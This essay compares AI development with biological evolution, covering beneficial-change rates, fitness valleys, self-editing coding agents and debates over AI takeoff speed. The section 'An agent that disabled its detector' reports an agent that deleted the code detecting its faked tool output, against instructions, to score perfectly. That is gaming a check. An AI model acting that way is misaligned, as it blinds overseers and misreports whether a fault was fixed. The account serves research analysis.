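The clearest advantage of a language model over blind mutation should be a higher beneficial fraction, the share of proposed changes that improve the score. A search has to test about 100 candidates for each improvement if 1 per cent of changes help, but only about eight if 13 per cent do.

Spiro (2026) compares AI design with biological evolution in the preprint *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*. He collected 935 ablation experiments from 161 publications. In these experiments, researchers remove or change one part of a system and measure the effect. Of the 568 experiments that removed a whole component, 68 per cent made the system worse, 19 per cent made little difference and 13 per cent improved it. Spiro puts the share of biological mutations that are beneficial at 1 to 6 per cent, and takes the gap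 as a measure of the advantage of directed search over blind search.

The comparison does not measure that advantage. Researchers usually remove a component from a finished design to show that it was useful. If the system improves, an earlier choice was a mistake. A proposed mutation is a change that someone hopes will help, and such changes could succeed much more or much less often than 13 per cent of the time.

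The hand-collected data are a more serious problem. Spiro collected 140 of the experiments by hand and used a language model to extract the other 795 from papers. None of the hand-collected cases was beneficial, compared with 15.3 per cent of the extracted ones. He attributes the difference to the hand-collected cases all being removals, while the extracted ones also include substitutions that improve performance. But the 13 per cent figure is for removals alone. If the 568 removals include all 140 hand-collected cases, about 17 per cent of the 428 extracted removals must have been beneficial.

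The papers chosen by hand were landmark papers, whose components may have been unusually good. Or the language model may sometimes have misread the direction of a score, for example by recording a higher error rate as an improvement. Either way, the headline figure depends entirely on the cases the language model extracted.

The biological evidence also has weaknesses. Measurements of individual mutations were available for only two of the organisms, so Spiro generated artificial samples from published summaries. This affects his claim that harmful and helpful changes have a similarly shaped distribution in biology and AI more than it affects the 1 to 6 per cent figure, which comes directly from the summaries. He also acknowledges that deliberate faults in ordinary software produce a similar shape, so it may be common to anything built from interacting parts.

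Even with perfect data, the fraction of changes that are beneficial depends on how good a design already is. In MacKay's model from the previous section, a blind change to one site helps 25 per cent of the time when 75 per cent of the sites are good, and 1 per cent of the time when 99 per cent are. Organisms have been adapting for a very long time, while many AI designs are only a few years old, so a higher beneficial fraction in AI could simply mean that its designs have more mistakes left to correct.

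The records that Pelleriti and colleagues studied are closer to the right kind of evidence, because they contain changes that language models proposed. Each run had 100 iterations, but the winning program was typically only six edits away from the starting program on mathematical problems and four on programming problems. About 4 to 6 per cent of the attempts therefore led to the winner, which shows that these systems discard most of what their language models propose. This percentage doesn't measure how many proposals were beneficial, since abandoned branches may also contain improvements.

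Spiro's preprint also reports data on convergence, in which separate lineages arrive at the same solution. He lists 14 features of AI architectures that different research groups invented three to five times. By his count, attention, normalisation and gating (letting one signal control how much of another passes through) were each invented five times. When he counted only inventions from different fields with no authors in common, each still had four.

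This fits the idea that some problems have only a few good solutions, which would help a proposer that already knows them. But unlike biological lineages, researchers can read each other's papers, so Spiro treats his counts as upper bounds. He also calculates that convergence per lineage is about 50,000 times as intense in AI as in biology, but this figure mainly reflects the choice of what to count as a lineage, which was about 20 research groups for AI and millions of species for biology.

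### Crossing a fitness valley

A language model has a more certain advantage when an improvement requires two changes that are each harmful alone, because it can propose both at once. A form with only one of the changes is in a fitness valley, meaning it is worse than both the starting point and the final improvement, so natural selection tends to eliminate it before the second change can occur.

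Suppose that an asexual population has N = 1,000,000 members. Each of the two mutations occurs with a probability of μ = 10⁻⁸ per birth. The first alone reduces fitness by s = 0.01, and the two together raise it by a = 0.01 above the starting level. As long as the half-finished form stays rare, a standard approximation for the rate of crossing is:

crossings per generation ≈ (Nμ/s) × μ × 2a

- Nμ is 0.01, so the first mutation appears about once every 100 generations. Its descendants decline by 1 per cent per generation, which means that each new mutation leaves about 1/s = 100 carriers in total before it disappears. On average there is therefore one carrier alive at a time.
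- That carrier's offspring has a probability of 10⁻⁸ of acquiring the second mutation.
- Even a beneficial double mutant usually dies out by chance while it is rare. It takes over the population with a probability of about 2a, or 2 per cent.

Multiplying these gives 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ crossings per generation, or one about every five billion generations. For bacteria that divide every twenty minutes, this is about 190,000 years. A population a thousand times as large would need five million generations.

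If the first mutation raised fitness by the same 0.01 instead, it would occur and take over in about 5,000 generations, and a second such mutation would take about 5,000 more. The valley therefore makes the same two changes take about 500,000 times as long.

Programs have many such valleys, and most are much deeper. If one edit refers to a new setting and another defines it, a program with only the first edit will crash. In the formula, a fatal first step means s = 1, and the wait rises to about 500 billion generations. AlphaEvolve's example prompt includes an instruction to add any new setting that the model's changes refer to. If the model makes both edits in one proposal, the search never has to keep the broken version, so the wait disappears. Even if only one proposal in a thousand contained the right pair, the search would need only about a thousand tests.

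In AI design, a new optimiser might perform worse than the old one until someone also changes the learning rate. An engineer or a language model that knows this can change both together. The edits that led AlphaEvolve to a new way of multiplying 4 × 4 matrices changed the optimiser and the range of learning rates, as well as the starting values and the error function.

That result still took 15 successive mutations. A model can skip a valley only if it can generate all the necessary changes and fit them into one proposal. It may also make small changes when larger ones would be more useful. Pelleriti and colleagues found that, compared with other edits, changes to a program's overall structure had about 1.55 times the odds of improving the score, and changes to its efficiency had about 1.61 times the odds. Yet the most common edit was adjusting numbers, which needs no language model and crosses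 few valleys.

### What remains of blind search

A language model can't reliably predict the score of its own proposal. On the Cloudcast task, 38 per cent of the independently written programs produced an error instead of a score. Programs that run can still score poorly, so the search has to test every proposal. This restricts AlphaEvolve to problems where proposals can be tested automatically.

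A high score can mislead even when the scoring code has no known flaw. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs that had improved on a programming contest's public tests and ran them on the private tests. Two of the four evolutionary systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems the researchers checked. Selection acts only on the score, whether a mutation was random or came from a language model's careful reasoning.

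The model's proposals also tend to resemble its training data. In AlphaEvolve's work on matrix multiplication, many of the edits were familiar techniques, such as adding noise or penalising large values. Combining them produced a new result, so this tendency isn't necessarily a weakness, but the model is less likely to propose an idea unlike anything in that data.

Models repeat themselves within a search too. Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30 per cent of the lines added in a typical run were exact copies of lines that the same lineage had deleted, often only about five iterations before. The share rose as the run went on in 118 of the 121 runs. Random mutation would almost never recreate a whole line of code, so this waste comes from the model's biases. One model's proposals may therefore contain far fewer different ideas than their number suggests.

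Luck still plays a part. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 proposals that had set a new best score and gave a model the prompt behind each one ten more times. The new programs almost always ran, but they were almost never identical to the original, and their typical score was 76 per cent of the original's. The prompt made a fairly good program likely, but setting a record usually depended on sampling an unusually good one.

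## What happens when a system edits the code that improves it?

A system that edits the code that improves it can become better at producing improvements, but experiments have shown this only on a small scale, and none has shown gains that reliably accelerate. AlphaEvolve changes other programs while its own search procedure stays the same. In the systems below, the program under selection also writes the changes for the next generation. The closest biological parallel is the evolution of evolvability, in which a lineage's genes affect how useful its future mutations will be.

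In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Ren, Chen and colleagues point out in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) that it depended on its user to interpret the results and remove the unproductive rules. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003) proposed a program that doesn't need a user to judge its changes, because it rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, because the effect of a change can depend on how developers trained the underlying model. An extra testing tool, for example, might help one coding agent and hinder another.

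### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a Python program around it, known as a scaffold. The scaffold contains the model's instructions and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The system then repeats this cycle:

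1. It picks a parent from an archive of every working agent so far.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's record of a failed task and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes that improvement into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, and 50 more if it can still edit code. The best agents attempt a further 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

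The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to a weight that rises with an agent's score and falls with the number of working children it already has:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + working children)

An agent that solves 50 per cent of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves 30 per cent but has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be chosen. The formula keeps the search from focusing entirely on the current best agent.

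Over 80 cycles, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents' changes were useful but fairly ordinary. For example, they learned to replace a single passage instead of overwriting a whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

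The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent twice included a child that scored lower than its parent. The system crossed these small fitness valleys because its archive kept the weaker children.

Only the scaffold evolved. The language models' weights, the tests, the instructions for diagnosing failures, and the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive all stayed fixed. The same models therefore produced every new idea, although later agents gave them better tools for carrying it out.

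### What self-editing and the archive contributed

Zhang and colleagues reran the search with parts of it removed or changed. The Polyglot scores here come from a subset of the exercises.

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot subset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent, before any search | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Initial agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
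| No archive: newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

On SWE-bench, the search raised the score by 19 points when the initial agent made every edit, and self-editing added another 11. The archive contributed more than self-editing did. Without it, an agent that edited itself gained only 3 points, because one bad edit damaged the only agent available to make the next one.

The comparison gave each version the same number of cycles but not the same budget. A SWE-bench run of the full system took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for the version with a fixed editor. Some of the extra cost arose because more of the full system's children could still edit code, about 51 per cent (roughly 41 agents) compared with 32.5 per cent (26 agents) for the fixed editor. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so testing the working agents would have cost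 about $14,000 for the full system and $9,000 for the fixed editor. Even so, a fair test would have let the version with the fixed editor spend the remaining $12,000.

The higher share of working children does not by itself show that the agents had become better at editing themselves, because agents also edited themselves in the version without an archive, and its share was 32.5 per cent too. The SWE-bench result comes from a single run, so chance may account for part of the 11 points. Results on the Polyglot subset were more consistent, averaging 40.7 per cent over three runs with a standard deviation of 2.3.

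Some of the gains carried over to other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the older Claude model used in the search, the final SWE-bench agent solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 19 per cent for the initial agent. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot helped the same model much less, raising its Polyglot score only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent.

### An agent that disabled its detector

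In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to correct a fault in its language model. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool, such as a list of passed tests, without running the tool. To detect this, the scaffold recorded a special marker whenever a tool ran. If the marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

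One agent got a perfect score of 2.0 after two edits by deleting the code that recorded the markers, even though its instructions said not to change them. The detector then found nothing, but the underlying fault remained. Another agent scored 1.67 by honest means, including removing invented tool output from the text. Hiding the scoring functions from the agents made this kind of cheating less common but didn't prevent it.

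The programs in the previous section exploited scoring mistakes in someone else's code. Here, the agent was allowed to edit some of the code used to measure it. Organisms can't do this, because their fitness is the number of offspring they actually leave, not a record of that number.

### How evolvability evolves

In biology, the source of variation can evolve. An organism's mutation rate depends on the enzymes that copy and repair its DNA, and its genes encode those enzymes. Genes that control development affect which traits a mutation will change together. After a gene is duplicated, mutations can give one copy a new function while the other continues to perform the old one.

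A changing environment can favour some of these arrangements over others. In the earlier beak example, the population responded far more strongly when selection favoured changing length and depth together than when it favoured changing them in opposite directions. Suppose that the seeds on an island alternate between large and small, favouring first long, deep beaks and then short, shallow ones. A lineage whose mutations usually change both traits together will adapt sooner after each switch. Its average advantage over a slower lineage is

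advantage = s × τ / T

where s is the cost of being badly adapted, τ is how many generations sooner it adapts, and T is the number of generations between switches. If s is 0.05, τ is 20 and T is 1,000, the advantage is 0.001. Selection can't reliably detect an advantage smaller than about one divided by the population size, so in a population of a few hundred birds chance would overwhelm it. In a population of a million, the faster lineage should eventually win. Some writers call this process selection for selectability, because it favours genomes whose common mutations match the changes that the environment repeatedly demands.

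Neural networks change in a similar way as they learn. The two-weight network in the first section had an output of 6, and the right answer was 10. Raising its first weight slightly changes the output 6 times as much as the weight, and raising the second changes it twice as much. The sum of the squares, 6² + 2² = 40, measures how far a training step can move the output. Researchers call this quantity the kernel, and in a larger network it is a table covering every pair of inputs. For a small step,

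change in output ≈ step size × kernel × 2 × (right answer − output)

This gives a change of 0.01 × 40 × 8 = 3.2, close to the actual change of 3.35. The kernel has the same role as the G matrix in Lande's equation, since each determines how strongly the system responds to a given pressure. But the step also raises the kernel from 40 to about 48.7, so the same gap would now produce a response 22 per cent larger.

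In some very wide networks, the kernel barely changes, and training uses only the directions available at the start, much as selection uses existing variation. When the kernel changes to suit the data, researchers call it feature learning. Feature learning corresponds to a change in the map from genes to traits.

The parallel has a weakness on both sides, because neither process selects strongly for changes that make later improvement easier. The kernel in the example grew as a by-product of reducing the current error, and its effect on later steps played no part in the update. Natural selection usually favours future adaptability only weakly. A gene that makes later mutations more useful has no advantage from this until such a mutation occurs. In a sexual population, recombination then separates the two. If they are on different chromosomes, only about half of the descendants that inherit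 the mutation in each generation also inherit the gene with it, so after five generations the two have stayed together in only about one in 32. Genes that improve evolvability therefore tend to spread because they also have some immediate benefit.

Evolvability can still increase without lowering present fitness. Many different genotypes produce the same traits, and a population can drift among them until it reaches some that are closer to useful new forms. Asexual populations are also a partial exception to the objection, because a helpful gene stays with the mutations it made possible.

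An archive removes most of these obstacles. It records every agent's descendants, so a program can calculate which ancestors led to good results and breed from them again. Natural selection can't return to an ancestor that died long ago, however successful its descendants have been. Each agent also inherits its parent's whole scaffold, so any feature that helps with later edits stays with the improvements it helps produce.

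### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine makes little use of this information, since it chooses parents by their own scores and the number of their working children. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's own score poorly predicts how well its descendants will do. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system, the correlation between the measure used to pick parents and their descendants' later success was only 0.27 to 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

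The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead scores a clade, the biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 6 of its 10 tests, but its descendants pass only 4 of 30. The clade has passed 10 of 40, or 25 per cent. If agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 18 of 30, its clade has passed 55 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula would tend to favour A if the two had equal numbers of children, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually breed from B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses with some randomness, so that clades with few results still get a chance. Clade scores had correlations of 0.78 with later success on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot.

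The system also tests agents on one task at a time, so it can stop spending money on an agent that keeps failing. On SWE-bench it reached 56.7 per cent, while the two earlier systems reached 53.3 and 50 per cent. It also used less than half the computing time of the longer run, and this saving is more impressive than the small lead in accuracy. One of the earlier systems stopped making changes after repeated errors, with more than half its budget left.

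Wang and colleagues also prove that perfect knowledge of each clade's prospects would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions in a simplified setting where only the final agent's performance matters and tests are repeatable. A real search has to estimate those prospects from the descendants it has already tested.

Choosing agents by clade score, which measures how well their descendants perform, selects directly for evolvability in the sense that matters to a breeder. But a high clade score doesn't show that an agent is good at improving code. Its descendants may do well because they inherited a good file editor, even if they are no better at making further changes. To separate these explanations, researchers have to test the agent's ability to make improvements on a new task outside its lineage.

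### Making the improver editable

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can also edit the way it decides what to improve. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the instructions for that step with coding in mind. An agent that gets better at coding can edit itself better, but one that gets better at judging research papers gains no such advantage. A hyperagent therefore combines, in one program, a task agent that does the job and a meta agent that can rewrite both the task agent and itself.

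This flexibility brought no clear gain over the Darwin Gödel Machine on coding. The score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, compared with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7. The gains appeared in predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and in writing the reward functions used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The scores are medians of five runs on tasks kept back for testing.

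| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the meta agent fixed | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The zeros exaggerate the gain, because the initial agent failed to give its verdicts in the required format and part of the improvement came from learning to use that format. The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted system was not statistically significant, but they reached that level without anyone rewriting the instructions for each subject.

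The more informative experiment used a new subject, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took meta agents that had developed during the paper and robot runs, stopped them from changing further, and had each produce up to 50 new grading agents. They measured how much the best new agent's test score exceeded the starting agent's. The initial meta agent had a median gain of zero, and agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine also achieved little, while the evolved meta agents produced substantial gains. In a further comparison, nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent rather than the task agent transferred with it.

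The meta agents developed some features, such as a lasting memory and a record of past performance, that would be useful in almost any project. This is good evidence that a system can improve its own ability to improve. But the initial meta agent usually couldn't produce one successful grader in 50 attempts, and improving one that is already competent may be much harder.

The Mendel Gödel Machine, which Liu and colleagues introduced in August 2026, chooses parents the same way as the Huxley-Gödel Machine but gives the agent more evidence about what to change. Besides the comparisons between lineages described earlier, it can show an agent its own record on two tasks at once.

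Suppose two failed tasks each depend on five parts of the scaffold, with two parts in common. If a single fault caused both failures, it must be in one of those two parts, so a random guess between them would be right half the time, compared with a fifth of the time when guessing from one failure alone. Liu and colleagues prove that such comparisons raise the chance of a correct repair, provided that the evidence does point to a shared cause. They assume the size of this advantage in their simulations, which therefore show how much it would help but not whether real agents have it.

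The system raised the Polyglot score of a Qwen model with 35 billion weights from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent. The same scaffold scored 96.9 per cent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These scores are far above the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but much of the difference comes from newer language models, since the Qwen model started well above the older system's final score. The result shows a better search procedure, but the system did not discover it, since people designed the new kinds of edit and set how often the system uses each.

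### A test for recursive improvement

A rising score is not enough to show that improvement has become recursive, because an ordinary search with a fixed improver also produces better and better agents. A proper test compares the improver before and after it has changed. Both versions should start with the same agent, work on tasks that neither has seen, and have the same computing budget:

gain = best new agent's score − starting agent's score

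If the later improver produces a larger gain, the system has become better at improving. Acceleration is a stronger claim and requires repeating the comparison over several rounds. Suppose that successive improvers, starting from the same agent, achieve gains of 10, 12, 13 and 13.5 points. Each gain is larger than the last, but if the pattern continues they will level off at 14. Gains of 10, 12, 14.4 and 17.3 would mean that each round makes the next improver 20 per cent more productive. The test must also be hard enough to keep scores well below 100 per cent, or the limit on scores will look like a slowdown.

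| System | What the main comparison varied | Computing budget | Evidence on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Self-editing or a fixed editor | Same number of cycles, more than twice the cost | Finished agents |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The rule for choosing parents and tests | Less than its rival's | Finished agents |
| Hyperagents | Initial or evolved meta agent | Up to 50 new agents each | The improver itself |
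| Mendel Gödel Machine | The evidence given to the editor | No extra task evaluations | Finished agents |

The hyperagents come closest to passing, but letting each improver produce 50 new agents does not quite equalize their budgets, because an improver that consults a memory and past results may use more computing power per proposal. The experiment also compares only two points, not a series of rounds. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that gains from one run can build on those of another, but say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

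*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the wider field. The survey, published in September and not yet peer-reviewed, distinguishes repeated optimisation from recursive improvement. It finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones, but it finds no reliable acceleration. The main obstacles include changes that interfere with one another, poor feedback and a lack of independent checks. The agent that deleted its markers is a clear example of the last two.

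The frozen language model is another limit, since a better scaffold can only make fuller use of abilities the model already has. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that future agents could rewrite their own training scripts and so change the model too. Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, try a small version of this, in which one agent edits both itself and a second agent that designs optimisation algorithms. Those algorithms contain small neural networks, so the system must train each candidate before scoring it. To limit computation during the search, it trains each one for only five passes.

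The same step would be far more expensive if the system were redesigning a large language model. Testing a new scaffold on 60 tasks cost $350, but testing a change to the training script would also require a training run. A system that redesigned its own model would therefore have far fewer trials to learn from, unless small training runs reliably predicted which changes would work at full size.

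## Does evolution's record predict how fast AI will improve?

Evolution's record is a weak guide to how fast AI will improve, because it includes both speedups and slowdowns. Human abilities grew very quickly by the standards of earlier evolution, and some writers conclude from this that AI could also improve suddenly. But bacteria kept in a constant environment adapt more and more slowly. Which case AI resembles depends on what developers select for, how much each system keeps of what its predecessors learned, and how long it takes to test a new design.

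### Yudkowsky's argument from hominid brains

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the most detailed case for rapid progress. He asks how much further improvement a mind gets by using its abilities to improve itself. He starts with the analogy of a nuclear pile, in which each neutron leads to an average of k new neutrons. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. In the first pile, built in Chicago in 1942, k reached 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes.

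A sceptic can argue that self-improvement has a k below 1 because returns on thinking are logarithmic. If a million units of work produce six units of improvement (the base-10 logarithm of a million), adding those six units to the next round of work raises the result only to 6.000003, so the process stalls at once.

Yudkowsky thinks the hominid record is evidence against the idea that each step needed ten times as much evolution as the one before. By his dates, 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million years separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. If the idea were right, the second interval should have been much longer than the first.

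Named fossils don't measure intelligence, so he also uses brain size. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains and consume about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allows a brain to do the same work with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking were worth little, selection would favour a smaller brain and using the saved energy elsewhere, such as in the immune system. Hominid brains grew instead, so better brain algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as efficient light bulbs can lead people to buy more lighting.

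This is good evidence against the claim that intelligence always needs exponentially more hardware, but it doesn't measure the returns. Yudkowsky concedes that the fourfold growth "tells us very little quantitatively".

Perhaps hominids simply experienced far stronger selection on their brains, which would hide diminishing returns. Yudkowsky replies that mutations with small benefits rarely spread. As in the fitness-valley example, a mutation that raises fitness by s takes over with a probability of only about 2s. When it does, the time it needs also depends on the population size, N:

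generations needed ≈ 2 ln(N) / s

In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the population, which takes about 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.03 per cent, the chance falls to 0.06 per cent and the time rises to 87,500 generations. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from chimpanzees, so if the benefits of better brains had become that small, little would have evolved.

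The formulas limit how far the fitness gain per mutation can have fallen, but a mutation's fitness gain isn't the same as its gain in intelligence. If hominids preferred clever mates, being slightly cleverer than a rival could have brought a large reproductive advantage. Yudkowsky acknowledges this possibility, which would weaken the argument considerably because an AI working on a technical problem gets no such advantage.

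Yudkowsky then extends the argument to engineers, whom he expects to have an easier time than evolution at every stage. Evolution, for example, has produced freely rotating wheels only a handful of times because the intermediate forms are useless, while an engineer can imagine the finished wheel. He would be astonished if engineers who took eighty years to build the equivalent of *Homo erectus* needed another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*.

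Using evolution's record to predict the speed of AI progress assumes that engineers pass through roughly the same stages. So far they haven't. In a published discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky himself described GPT-3 as less deeply general than a chimpanzee but better at a wide range of problems involving text. The time between two hominid species is therefore weak evidence about how fast AI will improve if its development doesn't pass through similar stages.

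### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares cites the human record as a reason to expect that some AI system will start performing well far outside the situations it was trained on, in subjects such as physics and bioengineering. He calls this a "sharp left turn". Humans reached the Moon without generations of selection among rocket engineers, and their machines abruptly raised the animal kingdom's records for speed, altitude and cargo capacity. Soares doesn't assume that the system rewrites itself, since humans pulled ahead of other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

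Paul Christiano had already answered the argument from chimpanzees in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which argues for a more continuous transition, though still a very fast one by ordinary standards. He expects world output to double over some four-year period (growth of about 19 per cent a year) before it first doubles within a single year.

He replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or the ability to accumulate culture. Their success depends mainly on other tasks, so a fairly simple change could have made them much better at science, technology and culture. Abrupt change is unsurprising in a trait that isn't under selection. AI developers, however, constantly select for usefulness, so they would probably find the simple improvements early, and usefulness would increase more smoothly.

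A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a post about Christiano's argument, compares this to a physicist who takes up abstract algebra and learns it much faster than an ordinary beginner. A graph of the physicist's ability in algebra would show a sudden jump, but only because the physicist had been working on something else before.

Richard Ngo suggests in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that culture might become useful abruptly even if evolution had been selecting for it. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, the skill passes through about ten people on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95 per cent it passes through about twenty, so a small improvement in copying doubles how long the skill survives. But a commenter points out that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so a species should gain them one after another, and its total stock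 of skills would grow more smoothly.

Ngo also suspects that developers will miss improvements, as evolution did. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons*. Ngo gives only a 30 per cent chance that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement. If an important idea goes unnoticed while computing power keeps growing, it could cause a larger jump when someone tries it.

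In the discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky replies that evolution adds genes slowly, so the step from chimpanzees to humans shows that a modest addition to an existing design can open up many subjects at once. Chimpanzees have perhaps 95 per cent of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10 per cent of the human effect on the world. He sees no reason why capability should be spread more evenly across AI designs.

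Christiano's reply is still the better guide to abilities that developers measure and pay for, because developers have a strong incentive to find small gains in them. It is less reassuring about abilities nobody is testing, which could improve sharply as a side effect of training for something else, as human scientific ability did during evolution.

### Learning that used to die with the learner

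In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope (2023) gives a different explanation for the jump in human progress. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes reach the next generation. Once humans could teach each other on a large scale, some of what they learned began to accumulate.

Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second. Over a twenty-year generation, that gives about 1.2 billion updates, while genetic evolution takes one step. Even if culture passes on only one part in 10,000 of this learning, the next generation receives the equivalent of more than 100,000 updates, so culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as the genes. These inputs are guesses, and a brain update may not be equivalent to a generation of selection, but the argument only requires the ratio to be very large.

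AI developers discard far less learning than evolution did, so they have no comparable gain to make by keeping it. To copy evolution, a developer would have to train a model for billions of steps, make one small change to its design, and delete everything it had learned. Developers instead put most of their computing power into the final training run. Pope doubts that all the tuning of GPT-4's design used even as much computation as its final training run. If he is right, keeping the results of that tuning could not produce a jump of several orders of magnitude.

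Yudkowsky had considered an argument like this ten years earlier. He accepted that speech and writing might have been a threshold that a species crosses only once, but he doubted that humans had fully crossed it. Human scientists spend years in school relearning what others already know, whereas a developer can copy a trained AI in full. He conceded that the first 1 per cent of knowledge-sharing might matter more than the remaining 99, but the printing press seems to be a counterexample, because it came long after writing and much faster progress followed it.

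In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes objects that passing on ideas is not enough for progress, because people also have to select the good ideas and keep building on them. He gives the example of mathematicians who shut themselves in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data, because they can judge whether an idea makes sense. An AI that can pass on ideas but cannot judge them may only spread nonsense.

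Byrnes therefore expects a further transition when AI systems can do all three in any subject. When he wrote, he thought public models couldn't do this to any significant degree because, like the amnesiac in his earlier comparison, they kept no lasting record of what they worked out. This resembles the bottleneck Pope describes, since a model that solves a problem for one user usually has to solve it again for the next. Developers recover some of this learning by training on successful answers, so removing the rest of the bottleneck may bring a smaller gain than culture brought to humans.

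Pope also allows for two other routes to very fast progress. AI systems could contribute to AI research, or they could run their own experiments to collect the data they need. He expects both to produce less abrupt change than human culture did. Byrnes thinks Pope underrates how much judgement matters when running experiments, because a good scientist may learn far more than a poor one from the same number of them.

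### Inheritance of acquired traits

A blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles their parent built up at work, because changes to muscles or brains during life are not normally written into the DNA of eggs and sperm. This is why biologists largely abandoned the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's idea that organisms pass on such acquired traits. Humans can partly get around this limit through culture, and AI systems can inherit acquired traits directly.

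| What a successor inherits | How it receives it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developers train a copy of the old model further | They may not fit a new architecture |
| Training data, including an older model's answers | The new model trains on them | Mistakes pass on too |
| Code and training methods | Developers copy the files | A method that suited one model may not suit another |
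| Notes made during use | The successor reads them | It may misread or overlook them |

A useful skill can spread through copies of an AI system faster than a useful gene spreads through a population. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene with a 3 per cent advantage needed 875 generations to reach everyone in the population. If one copy of an AI system learns a useful skill and its developer saves the new weights, every later copy can have the skill immediately.

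A new model trained from random weights inherits much less. Pope concedes that developers made each new generation of models this way, but argues that they lose little by it because every leading model uses far more computation than the last. If each model uses four times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used a quarter, plus a sixteenth, plus a sixty-fourth and so on, or a third of the new model's computation. Even if developers could reuse all that earlier training perfectly, they would gain only about a third of one training run.

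Direct inheritance speeds up the spread of improvements much more than it speeds up their discovery. Someone still has to find each new improvement, and copying a model makes that easier only if the copied abilities are useful for research.

### The cost of replaying evolution

Some forecasters have tried to estimate how much computation evolution used, assuming that engineers could repeat the search if they found no better method. Cotra (2020) estimated in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* that simulating the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries, from the first animals with neurons onwards, would take about 10⁴¹ operations. Over a billion years, that averages about 3 × 10²⁴ operations a second, equivalent to 3 × 10²⁰ tiny worms whose nervous systems each perform 10,000 operations a second.

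The largest training runs now use roughly 10²⁷ operations, although developers rarely publish the figure. Replaying evolution would take about 100 trillion times as much computation. If training runs grew fivefold every year, they would reach that amount in about twenty years.

Large AI training runs are much closer in computation to a single human life than to evolution. Yudkowsky uses a crude figure of 10¹⁶ operations a second for the human brain, which comes to about 10²⁵ operations over thirty years. A large training run uses perhaps a hundred times that, and such runs have already produced systems that do better than most people on many written tasks. Useful AI clearly does not require repeating evolution's search.

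However, comparing evolution with the training of a language model leaves out what the model gains from human text. People with evolved brains and thousands of years of culture wrote that text, so the model doesn't have to invent language or arithmetic. Training on human writing takes relatively little compute, but this doesn't tell us how much compute it would take to repeat the evolutionary search that produced the writers.

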